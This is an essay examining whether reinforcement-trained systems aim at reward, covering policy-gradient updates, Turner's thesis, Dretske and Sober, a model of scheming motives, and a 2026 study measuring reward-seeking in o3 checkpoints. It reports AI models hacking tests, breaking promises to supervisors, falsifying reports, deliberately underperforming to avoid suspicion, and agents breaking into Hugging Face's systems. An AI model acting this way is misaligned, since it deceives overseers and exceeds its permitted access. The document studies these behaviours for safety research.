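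People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann draw a more hopeful conclusion from this. Since behaviour and simplicity aren't enough to justify these judgements, people must share further assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small number would be enough. Hempel's explanation of Louis XIV needed the premise that Louis was a rational agent, and an explanation of the model's moves needs a similar premise. It has to specify *how* rational the model is, because otherwise the model's objective doesn't imply any particular behaviour.

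Such assumptions are probably less reliable for learned systems than for people. We expect other people to want food and company and to be bad at estimating probabilities, because we know many people and are people ourselves. We have much less experience of how a network trained on text and rewards goes wrong. Its makers know what they rewarded, but the network's objective may be different. In the cliff experiment, the best-fitting objective was narrower than the reward, even though the policy was perfect. If a network has learned imperfectly, its objective could differ from the reward in many more ways.

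Dennett accepts that if two objectives predicted a system's behaviour equally well in every possible situation, there might be no further fact about which of them it really has. That seems right if an objective is only a way of predicting behaviour. But if the objective is supposed to cause the choice, the two explanations can imply different things about what is inside the system. Suppose a delivery robot turns right only from habit. Saying that it "wants the larger reward" may then mean only that it would turn left if the larger reward were on the left. Even that prediction may be false, because the robot might still turn right from habit.

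## The view that reward explains the system's formation, not its aims

A delivery robot might turn right only from habit. It has the habit because right turns brought more reward on average, so the training process made them more likely. This explains the right turns without attributing any aim to the robot. Some researchers think we should read most explanations by reward in this way, as accounts of how training formed a system. Whether the system pursues reward, or anything else, is then a separate question.

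### The policy-gradient update

Their argument begins with the rule for changing a network's weights. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of such rules, which he called REINFORCE. In modern notation, the change in the weights after an action is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

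Here $\theta$ is the weights, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. The gradient at the end is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action just taken more probable. The number before it, $\alpha(r - b)$, determines how far to move them and whether to move them along that direction or against it. In this number, $\alpha$ is a small step size, $r$ is the reward, and $b$ is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward.

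Suppose that the robot's policy has only one weight, $w$, and that the robot turns right with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. Training starts with $w = 0$, so $p$ is 1/2. For a policy like this, the gradient is $1-p$ after a right turn and $-p$ after a left turn. If the baseline is 3.5, the average return before training, and the step size is 0.1, the first trip has one of these effects:

| Trip | Reward | Reward minus baseline | Gradient | Change in $w$ |
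|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.075 |
| Right, customer at home | 10 | +6.5 | +0.5 | +0.325 |
| Right, customer out | 0 | −3.5 | +0.5 | −0.175 |

A left turn makes right turns more likely because it brings less reward than average. A lucky right turn raises the probability of turning right from 50 to 58 per cent, and an unlucky one lowers it to 46 per cent. The two kinds are equally common, so their average effect is also +0.075.

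Reward appears in this calculation only as part of the multiplier. The policy's input is what the robot detects at the fork, which doesn't include the reward. If the makers added 100 to every reward and to the baseline, every change in $w$ would stay the same, and training would produce the same robot.

But Williams also proved that, on average, these updates move the weights in a direction that increases expected reward. The training process can therefore be described as climbing towards more reward. The dispute is over whether the policy it produces does anything similar when it acts.

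Developers train language models with versions of the same rule. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses GRPO, a method for improving models' reasoning, by starting from REINFORCE and treating the model's whole answer as one action. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) examines GRPO alongside other policy-gradient methods, including PPO, which is also common. These methods differ mainly in how they estimate the average reward and how much they let the policy change at once. PPO trains a critic to estimate the average, and limits the change by no longer making an action more probable once its probability has risen by a set proportion.

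*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a method that needs no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others. If one of four answers is right and gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the multiplier is 1 for the right answer and −1/3 for each wrong one. Every word of an answer gets the same multiplier, so if the right answer contained a joke, this update makes the joke more likely too, even though it did not contribute to the reward. With enough samples the effect will fade, unless jokes and right answers tend to occur together.

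### Turner's two claims

The AI researcher Alex Turner drew two conclusions from this in his essay "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022). One is that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value reward mainly and for its own sake. The other is that reward doesn't measure how good an outcome is. He thinks of reward as a chisel that carves patterns of thought into a network.

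Turner illustrates this with a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite tastes good, and the person's brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it will be fun to see my friends". If the person had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", the brain would have strengthened that thought too, and with enough repetition the person might have come to pursue reward for its own sake. But people on their way to a pizza shop mostly think about the shop and the pizza.

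In Turner's other main example, a person trains a robot to clear up rubbish by pressing a button whenever it puts some in the bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the rubbish reaching the bin, such as one that makes the robot grab any rubbish it sees. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but Turner questions why it would. Pressing the button would only make it more likely to do so again, and nothing in its training has made it care about that. If it cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot that spent its time pressing buttons would clear up less.

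Turner argues that training can select for systems that get a lot of reward without producing systems that want reward. If such selection had to produce that desire, natural selection would have made people care about passing on their genes. Yet hardly anyone cares about that as such, and many people use contraception. Selecting for reward also selects equally for whatever accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward.

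The second claim is easier to accept, at least about single rewards. The warehouse robot's altered reward added 10 points when the robot visited the shelf and subtracted them when it left, although the visit was no better than before. The makers care about the total for a whole shift. That total still ranks policies from better to worse, so reward can express a ranking even if no single reward does.

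Turner limits his argument to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which update a policy without building a model of the environment to plan with. He grants that a system designed to plan for maximum reward would pursue it. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the most reward, but they generally require it to keep trying every option. A person who learned this way would have to try every drug, and a robot would soon wreck itself.

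In 2025 Turner made a more important concession, that training on human feedback may strengthen thoughts about reward that a language model already has. Critics had earlier asked why an untrained agent shouldn't think "if I clear up this rubbish, I'll get reward", and he had replied that it might as well think "if I clear up this rubbish, the wall will be blue". That reply is reasonable for a network that starts with random weights. But developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, some of which is about rewards and how AI systems are trained, so the model can have thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

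The same fact weakens the comparison with evolution, though it doesn't simply favour Turner's critics. Our distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could hardly have made them pursue it as such. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that language models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape the models' motives. A model can therefore start with the ideas of pleasing the grader and helping the user, and its rewards may strengthen either.

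### Whether a policy ever gets reward

Sam Ringer restates Turner's argument in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022). He objects to the common comparison between reinforcement learning and training a dog with biscuits, in which the dog likes biscuits and learns that sitting brings them. Ringer argues that a network never receives anything like a biscuit. It acts for a while, and then the training process calculates the rewards and changes the network's weights. He thinks a better comparison is telling a hundred dogs to sit, killing those that don't, and breeding from the rest. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, though none of them has ever had a biscuit.

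Ringer uses this to explain what happened when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Ringer says the rewards had favoured two rules, "go to the coin" and "go right", which had the same effect in every training level. If we assume instead that the agent wanted coins during training, we have to explain why it stopped wanting them.

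This is a good explanation, but it doesn't depend on the absence of biscuits. Suppose we ask a dog sums, put numbers on the floor, and give it a biscuit for putting its paw on the right answer. If the answer is always six, the dog will learn to put its paw on the six, however much it wants the biscuits. As in CoinRun, the training left open which of two rules the dog would learn, in this case choosing the right answer or choosing the six.

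Information about reward can also reach the network. In many systems, including Leela, the policy and the critic share the main body of the network. Training the critic to predict reward then changes the part that the policy uses, so the policy may have detailed information about reward. Decision transformers take the desired amount of reward as an input. Ringer limits his claim to the plainest forms of reinforcement learning, where the policy indeed doesn't receive the reward. But people pursue many things they have never received, so the fact that a policy doesn't receive reward can't show that it doesn't aim at it.

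### Whether training favours policies that aim at reward

Critics of Turner answer that a policy aiming at reward will often get more of it than a policy aiming at the task. Suppose a model writes programs and earns one point of reward whenever its program passes the tests. In 95 of every 100 tasks the tests are sound, and in the other 5 they contain mistakes, so only a faulty program can pass. Over those 100 tasks, a model that tries to write what the user asked for earns 95 points, while one that tries to pass the tests earns 100. If training keeps increasing reward, it should eventually produce the second kind of model.

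This argument is right about which policy scores higher, but it leaves out how training would produce that policy. The two policies write the same programs on the 95 sound tasks, so they differ in reward only on the other 5. Training can only reinforce what the model actually does, so if the model almost never writes the faulty program, the extra points may never affect an update. A third policy would also earn 100 points by writing what the user asked for but copying the mistake whenever the tests contain a certain kind of error. This policy does not involve a general aim of passing tests or earning reward.

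Critics reply that networks do learn ways of thinking that they didn't start with. GPT-3 began with random weights and ended up using the meanings of words. Turner answers that predicting text is a different kind of training, because the correct next word is always available and the training process can calculate exactly how to make it more probable. Reinforcement learning scores only the answers that the model has tried. This difference matters when the model has no chance of finding the reward, but it matters much less for a pretrained model that knows what tests are and how programmers cheat on them, since that model will probably try the faulty program eventually.

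Turner and his critics also disagree about how an agent that can foresee its own training would act. Suppose past rewards have given an agent a liking for raspberries, and it can now enter a maze containing a blueberry that carries a hundred times the reward. Turner thinks the agent might stay out, because it can predict that eating the blueberry would turn it into one that seeks blueberries instead. One critic finds this bizarre, arguing that an agent able to predict such a large change to its weights must also be able to predict the large reward that would cause it, and that a sensible planner would go and get that reward.

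Whether the planner would enter the maze depends on how it ranks its plans. It enters if it ranks them by predicted reward, but if it ranks them by how many raspberries they lead to, its prediction about the blueberry gives it a reason to stay away. A planner can predict reward without ranking plans by it, just as a smoker can predict that a cigarette would be pleasant and still prefer to refuse it.

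### When the trained network is itself a learner

Another objection concerns what a model-free method can train. Suppose a machine has two levers and only the left one pays out. We use REINFORCE to train a network with no memory, and it learns to pull the left lever. If we then stop training and make the right lever pay out instead, the network keeps pulling the left one indefinitely. This network fits Turner's description perfectly.

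Now suppose we train a network that has a memory and can observe its past payouts. The better lever pays 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and we switch them every so often during training. A player who is 95 per cent sure that the left lever is better should become less sure each time it fails to pay, because a failure is four times as likely on the worse lever. Ignoring the small chance of another switch, the odds go from 19 to 1 down to 4.75, then 1.19, then 0.30. The player's confidence falls from 95 per cent to 83, then 54, then 23, so the player should try the right lever after the third failure.

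Training can produce a network that does much the same with its weights frozen. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) review this kind of training and say that the resulting learners behave as if they had a probabilistic model of their task. The training rule contains no such model. So we can't infer that a policy is model-free from the fact that its training method is, and Turner's restriction protects his first claim less well than it seems to.

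It is less clear how much this proves. A comment on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* argues that any intelligent policy must be able to learn while it runs, so we should expect this result and not treat it as evidence that the network internally searches for the best action. The network also pursues payouts that it observes. These were the same as the reward during training, and the network continues to choose by them after training, when there is no reward. If an engineer fed it false payouts, it would presumably follow those.

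So a trained network can aim at something very close to reward, and it's natural to call a network that keeps track of the rewards it receives a reward-seeker. Turner's opponents have shown that policy gradients can produce such a system, though his own examples show that they don't have to. The update rule is the same in both cases, so to explain the difference we have to look at the inputs, the tasks, and what the network could do beforehand.

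### Triggering and structuring causes

Both sides agree that past rewards help to explain why the system acts as it does, and Fred Dretske worked out a theory of such explanations in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske 2004) distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause comes before the effect and regularly produces it. A structuring cause is what made the trigger produce that effect and not some other. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

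In the same way, reaching the fork triggers the robot's right turn, and its training is the structuring cause. "Why did it turn right?" can be a question about either cause. Reaching the fork explains why the robot turned just then, while the rewards explain why forks make it turn right.

Dretske wanted to use this distinction to show how the meaning of a thought can explain an act. Like Davidson, he had to answer the worry that a belief has its effects only through its physical features. In that case, the fact that it is a belief can seem irrelevant to the act. *It Is What You Think* quotes his comparison with a brick that breaks a window, where the fact that the brick was made in Hoboken is irrelevant to why the window broke.

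His solution relies on learning. Suppose a rat lives in a box with a lamp and a bar, and pressing the bar produces food only when the lamp is on. A state of the rat's brain, L, occurs when the lamp is on. At first L has no effect on pressing, but after some training L causes it, because L occurs when the lamp is on, which is when pressing produces food. If L had occurred at random, pressing in response to L would have produced less food, and the rat wouldn't have formed the link. So the fact that L indicates that the lamp is on is a structuring cause of the rat's behaviour. Dretske adds that L now has the *function* of indicating that the lamp is on, which is why L can be mistaken. If a knock on the head triggers L while the lamp is off, the rat wrongly represents the lamp as being on.

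Critics objected that this makes meaning important only in the past. Figdor (2003), in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, reports the common complaint that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not how the meaning of a state plays a part in each particular act. Figdor argues that one can extend Dretske's account of behaviour to mental states themselves.

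The intervention test clarifies the complaint. If an experimenter had broken the connection between L and the lamp during training, the rat would not be pressing the bar today. If she breaks it this afternoon and then triggers L with an electrode, the rat will still press. So what L indicates affected how the rat's brain developed, but it does not affect this press once L has occurred.

Dretske can reply that he identifies behaviour with the whole process in which L causes the pressing, so he is explaining that process rather than the press itself. What L indicates does explain why the process exists. In a living rat, it may also explain why the process continues, because if L stopped indicating the lamp, pressing would no longer be rewarded and the link between L and pressing would weaken. But developers often freeze a network's weights when they release it. After that, what its internal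 states indicate can no longer affect which actions they cause, so the critics' complaint fully applies.

CoinRun raises a further difficulty for Dretske's theory. Suppose an internal state made the agent run right during training. Throughout training, this state indicated both the coin and the end of the level, and both facts could have helped to earn the reward. To apply Dretske's theory, we have to say which fact explains why the state came to make the agent run right. We can do that only by asking what would have happened if the coin had been elsewhere, and the training contained no such levels. So the history of reward may leave open what a state is about, for the same reason that it leaves open which rule the agent has learned.

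### Selecting and teaching

Ringer says we should think of reinforcement learning as selection, and philosophers of biology have long argued over what selection explains. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagines a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admissions policy explains why every child in the room can read, but not why Sam, one of those children, can. Without the policy, there would be other children in the room, but Sam would still be able to read, so an explanation of his reading has to mention his lessons.

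Sober concluded that natural selection explains what a population is like, but not why any individual in it has its traits. Dretske used this point to separate instinct from learning. When a moth dives at the sound of a bat, selection explains why the surviving moths are the kind that dive. But an individual moth dives because of the genes it inherited. Nothing that happened to it made the sound of a bat lead to a dive, whereas the rat was itself trained.

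Karen Neander replied that Sober had overlooked what selection does over many generations. Suppose an eye needs two mutations, and the second is useful only to animals that already have the first. If the second occurs once in a million births, and only ten animals in each generation carry the first, an animal will hardly ever have both. If selection has spread the first mutation to a million animals per generation, we should expect about one such animal in every generation. Selection has therefore helped to bring the complete eye into existence, as well as spreading it afterwards. Sober could still say that any particular animal has eyes because it inherited the genes for them. But Neander seems right that selection isn't only a filter on things that would have existed anyway.

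Ringer's hundred dogs are like Sober's classroom. The breeder's selection explains why all the remaining dogs sit, but no dog learned to sit. Policy-gradient training, by contrast, usually alters one network repeatedly. The delivery robot that turns right is the same robot that once turned left half the time, so its rewards, like Sam's lessons, can explain why this robot turns right. Ringer's comparison better fits some other training methods, which make many copies of a network with random changes and keep the best.

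Sober's distinction still applies in two other cases. Developers often train several versions of a model and release the one that does best in testing. The testing explains why the released model is a well-behaved one, just as an admissions policy explains why a classroom has the students it does, but the training explains how that model came to behave as it does. Similarly, an update within a single network may strengthen one existing pattern more than another. The reward then explains why that pattern became dominant but not where it came from, which in a language model may be the text it was trained on.

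Neander's reply applies here too. A policy-gradient method learns from what the current policy does, so each update changes the experience available to the next one. A robot that has started turning right more often gets more experience of the road on the right, and it may learn to ring the customer's bell, which it could not have learned at the fork. Past rewards therefore help explain which new patterns could arise, as well as which old ones survived.

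### Different motives with the same behaviour

Even if many motives lead to reward and training strengthens whatever does, we might still be able to predict which of them a system will end up with. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) proposes a way to do this. The model treats an AI's decisions as the result of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence what it does. A pattern has influence to the extent that the AI would have acted differently without it. Training increases a pattern's influence if the pattern leads to rewarded behaviour. A pattern counts as a motive for something if it favours actions it "believes" will bring that thing about. Mallen and Shlegeris use these words only to predict behaviour, and do not claim that the network contains separate parts that are beliefs or motives.

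They draw a diagram of causes and effects to predict which patterns will do well. For a model that writes programs, the diagram might start with the model's actions, which affect which tests pass and how highly a grader rates the answer. These determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns still have influence when the developer releases the model. That influence then affects what happens in the world. According to this diagram, three kinds of motive do as well as possible.

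| Kind of motive | What the model pursues | Why training keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or influence after release | It is aiming at what keeps it in place |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that influence after release would serve | It plays along in order to keep its influence |
| A patchwork | Passing tests, flattering the user, and so on | Together these add up to high reward |

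All three models might write the same programs during training, including faulty ones that pass faulty tests, but they could behave very differently after release. The reward-seeker keeps looking for high scores. The schemer may try to gain power, since power is useful for almost any long-term goal. The patchwork may go on much as before, or do something odd when its separate motives conflict. Similarly, curiosity, a taste for risk and the wish for status probably helped our ancestors to survive, but today they lead people into different careers.

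Models with these motives would behave differently in some situations even before release. Suppose developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful, to see which models accept. A model that cares only about reward accepts, even if it expects the developers to train the behaviour out of it afterwards. A model that wants to keep its influence refuses, but so does a model that doesn't want to do harm, so the developers learn little from a refusal alone.

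The motive the developers intended may not be among those that earn the most reward. If faulty tests sometimes penalise a model for doing what the user asked, training will weaken its motive to do so. Mallen and Shlegeris don't infer that the motive will disappear. They compare their account to Bayesian reasoning, in which we start with an estimate of how likely each hypothesis is and adjust it as evidence comes in. Current models often finish training without finding every trick that would have earned more reward, and much of their behaviour still resembles what they learned from text.

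When two motives lead to the same rewarded behaviour, training favours neither, so which one develops depends on how likely each was at the start. Countless long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, which seems to make scheming likely. But a schemer has to work out each time that getting reward serves its goal, and a model that pursues reward directly is faster because it skips this step. A patchwork of habits is faster still, but it does badly on unfamiliar tasks, where a model with a general motive can work out what to do. Training on a wide variety of tasks should therefore favour general motives. No one knows how to quantify these considerations, so this framework is more useful for showing what a prediction depends on than for making one.

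It also leaves out changes that don't come from training. Mallen has since stressed that an AI's own reflection may turn out to be the main source of its motives, and that AIs that remember and communicate may acquire motives from one another, as people do from their culture. A model that noticed a conflict between helping users and passing tests might think it over and settle on one. The rewards would still explain how it acquired both motives, but we would need to know how it weighed them to explain its choice.

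## Whether trained systems aim at the reward itself

Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, tells a story about a robot that collects stamps. When offered a choice of trinkets, it always takes whichever will leave it with the most stamps, and it takes a bottle cap only if it expects to trade the cap for a stamp soon. Some philosophers watch it and call it a stamp collector. Then they discover that a computer in its head controls it, that the computer learns about the world only through a few sensors, and that its memory contains a count of its stamps. They conclude that the robot can't be after stamps, because stamps are outside its head, and that it must be trying to raise the count.

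Some people say that a system trained on reward can only be maximising a number inside itself. Soares describes philosophers who make the same argument about a stamp-collecting program, claiming that it can only be maximising its internal count of stamps. Soares thinks they make two mistakes. They assume that the program controls its memory more directly than it controls the stamps, when both are just things that its actions may affect. They also say that it chooses whatever raises the count, without explaining how it makes that choice. A better explanation is that the program builds a model of the world from its sensors, predicts how many stamps it would have after each available action, and outputs the action with the highest prediction.

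The predictions are numbers inside the robot, and they cause its choices. If an engineer overwrote one of them, the robot might do something else, just as the chess program played the bishop when its score for the rook move was lowered. But the robot uses these numbers to rank its actions by how many stamps it predicts each will produce, and it isn't trying to make the numbers larger.

Someone could build a robot that did try to raise its count, by predicting how each action would change the counter in its memory and choosing the one that would raise it most. To find out which robot we have, we can offer it a choice between one stamp and an extra ten on the counter with no stamp. Soares's robot takes the stamp. His philosophers reply that turning down the extra ten must have raised some other internal quantity even more, and they say the same however large we make the number. Their theory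 then fits anything the robot could do, like the theory that a person only ever wants to do exactly what she is doing.

This refutes the argument that every trained system must aim at reward, but some systems might still do so. A system could rank its actions by the reward it predicts, and it would then aim at reward as the robot aims at stamps. We also need to know what the robot believes to interpret its refusal, because a robot that cared only about its counter would take the stamp too if it didn't believe that anyone would add the ten.

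### Cases that separate reward from the task

When doing the task always brings the reward, a system that aims to do the task behaves the same as one that aims at the reward. The CoinRun agent of 2022 kept running to the right even after the researchers had moved the coin. This is equally strong evidence against the coin and the reward as its aim, since it had always earned the reward by reaching the coin. But moving the coin could not have shown which of those two an agent was aiming at. That would have required a level in which the coin earned nothing, and an agent that could recognize this.

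A language model has read about graders, the programs or other models that score an AI system's output, and it can work out what a grader is likely to check. If a model writes a faulty program that passes faulty tests, it might be seeking reward, or it might just have a habit of producing whatever the tests expect. To distinguish these explanations, we need to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. If it comes to believe that the tests no longer affect its score, a model with the habit should keep matching the tests, whereas a reward-seeking model should switch to satisfying whatever it thinks the grader checks instead.

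### Changing beliefs about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The "grader" may be the process that scores answers during training, or a test or monitor used later. The definition covers models that value approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training, so it includes both the schemers and the reward-seekers of the behavioural selection model.

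Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be the simplest way to change a model's belief about it, but the model might not believe the statement or might recognise it as a test. In one trial, a model's answer looked like loyalty to users, but the model said that it should side with them because graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues instead trained the belief into the model. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks, as if the belief were true. They then trained the model under test to predict the text of these documents. The documents describe what somebody prefers but never show an AI system complying, because the model might imitate the compliance.

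The preferences concern three style choices in the programming language Python, none of which has a right answer: whether to enclose text in single or double quotation marks, whether to build a list in one expression or with a loop, and whether a program should handle errors or stop at once. The documents ascribe these preferences to four "authorities": OpenAI's grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law. The researchers included the last, based on an invented Digital Code Clarity Act, as a control and expected it to matter least.

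Early trials with one authority at a time failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that aimed to please users could follow the grader's taste because it took that taste as evidence of what users like.

The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers double quotes and the leadership prefers single quotes, and another copy on documents that say the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy uses double quotes, the measure is

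$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader double, leadership single}) - R(\text{grader single, leadership double}).$$

A positive gap means that the grader has more influence than the leadership. Suppose that a model uses double quotes half the time, that learning the grader's preference shifts that rate by 30 percentage points, and that learning the leadership's shifts it by 10. The first copy then uses double quotes 50 + 30 − 10 = 70 per cent of the time and the second 50 − 30 + 10 = 30 per cent, which gives a gap of 40. The gap depends only on the difference between the two influences, not on the size of each, so it would be 0 both for a model that each authority shifted by 30 points and for a model that ignored both.

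For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds, so that a rise from 50 to 60 per cent counts as much as a rise from 90 to about 93 per cent. Otherwise, a style that a model already used almost always could show little effect, because its rate could barely rise.

The researchers first tried the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. The version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers blame that version's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and the training moved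 it towards users on every set. They may be right, but the result suggests that we should trust the method more to detect changes in a model than to show which authority it favours when the gap is small.

### What happened over OpenAI's training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so these are not the versions the public used. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three matters of style and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

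Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority opposed it. In each case, the estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, which is some evidence against the possibility that the grader's lead grew because the other authorities lost influence. If users had lost influence, their lead over EU law should have shrunk, assuming EU law had little influence to begin with, but it didn't.

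The increase was uneven. On tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the grader had probably fallen relative to users (the probability that it had risen was only 0.171), and the researchers don't know why.

They also tested something more serious than quotation marks. A model has to finish a coding task with an editing tool that it isn't yet allowed to use. To get permission, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it can finish the task only by breaking the promise. Before the test, one copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and another copy learned the reverse. The promise-breaking rates were:

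| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise almost as often as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing. Reading that the grader rewards honesty made it break the promise far less often. Perhaps the model already assumed that graders care about finished tasks, which would be a sensible guess after a long training run on coding. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. In a second test, where a model had to falsify a regulatory report to succeed, the gap between the two copies was also small early in training and large late in training.

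Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two further models by rewarding them for passing tests until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model followed the grader's taste when building lists. Averaged over the three opposing authorities, the gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, it rose from 2 points to 15. Nothing in the documents was about editing tests, so a narrow habit of tampering would not explain why these models also changed how they wrote lists.

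These results are evidence against extending Turner's thesis to language models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. The late o3 checkpoint seems to fit the exception he allowed, in which training strengthens thoughts about reward that a model already has. But the experiment can't show whether the checkpoint valued the grader's approval for its own sake.

### Other explanations of the growing gap

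In the intervention test, training on thousands of documents may change more than one belief. The researchers matched the documents for length and number, and comparing the two copies cancels any effect they share. But the comparison would not remove an effect that favoured the grader and grew during training.

Differences in recall could produce such an effect. Every checkpoint recalled the documents about equally well when asked directly, but the late checkpoint mentioned their content more often while coding, even in reasoning of the same length. On ten of the task sets, it did so in about 11 per cent of the longest pieces of reasoning, compared with 1 per cent for the early checkpoint. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap against each authority still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997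 in each case. But on those ten sets, the filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers, so this control relies on few cases.

Long training on graded tasks might also make a model more likely to believe that graders care about quotation marks than that executives do. To check this, Højmark and colleagues asked early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were. The ratings fell slightly for all the authorities alike. The researchers call this weak evidence against the explanation, because a model's rating of a document may not reflect how strongly training on that document affects it.

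They propose but did not run a further test, in which the grader's preferences would conflict with Python's official style guide. A model that has become a better programmer may associate style with graders more readily than with users or company leaders, whatever its aims. The style guide is at least as closely associated with style, so the result would be more convincing if the model followed the grader over the guide.

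The evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks, and nearly every rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. When the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates differed by at most 6 points, which is small compared with a gap of 78, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. A bigger worry is that the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so if a new model showed no gap, we wouldn't know whether it was indifferent to its grader or had failed to apply what it had read.

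### Models that mention their graders unprompted

Some models reason about graders without any such training. Højmark and colleagues collect several reports of this from 2026. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the company's tests of the model, early versions guessed what a grader would check and tailored their answers to it. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI researchers found that reasoning about graders became more common over the same o3 run.

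Such reasoning shows that a model has the concept of a grader, which the CoinRun agent presumably lacked, but not that the model acts on it. A model could think about its grader and then ignore it, and written reasoning may not reveal the causes of a choice at all. The frequency of such reasoning also depends on the setting. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. One of these tests asks for an odd number and displays a note that the grader rewards even ones, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary use.

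A model can also be sensitive to graders without mentioning them. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is better evidence than the model's own words that something about the grader was affecting its behaviour, though the steering may also have disturbed other things.

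In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" wanting to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than wanting to steal answers. The investigators drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for answers. They also went to great lengths to get around a check on their methods that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented. Their belief about the scorer explains this effort, as Othello's false belief explains why he killed Desdemona.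 But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and many joined in partly from a general inclination to help their peers, so a wish for a high score of one's own doesn't explain everything. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and found that these often made mistakes and adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, and they could not run the main model again to see what it would have done if it had believed something different about the scorer.

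## Whether stored evaluations drive choices in brains and networks

For some systems, an engineer can tell from the design, without inferring it from behaviour, whether an evaluation played a part in a choice. She checks whether the system reads a stored value when it turns a situation into an action. The brain has no designer, and a neural network's design doesn't specify what its trained weights do, so experimenters have to find something that looks like an evaluation, change it, and see whether the choice changes too.

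### Designs that consult an evaluation when they act

Q-learning plainly consults one. The learner stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the action value of each action in each situation. When it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, gets reward $r$ and arrives in situation $s'$, it corrects the estimate:

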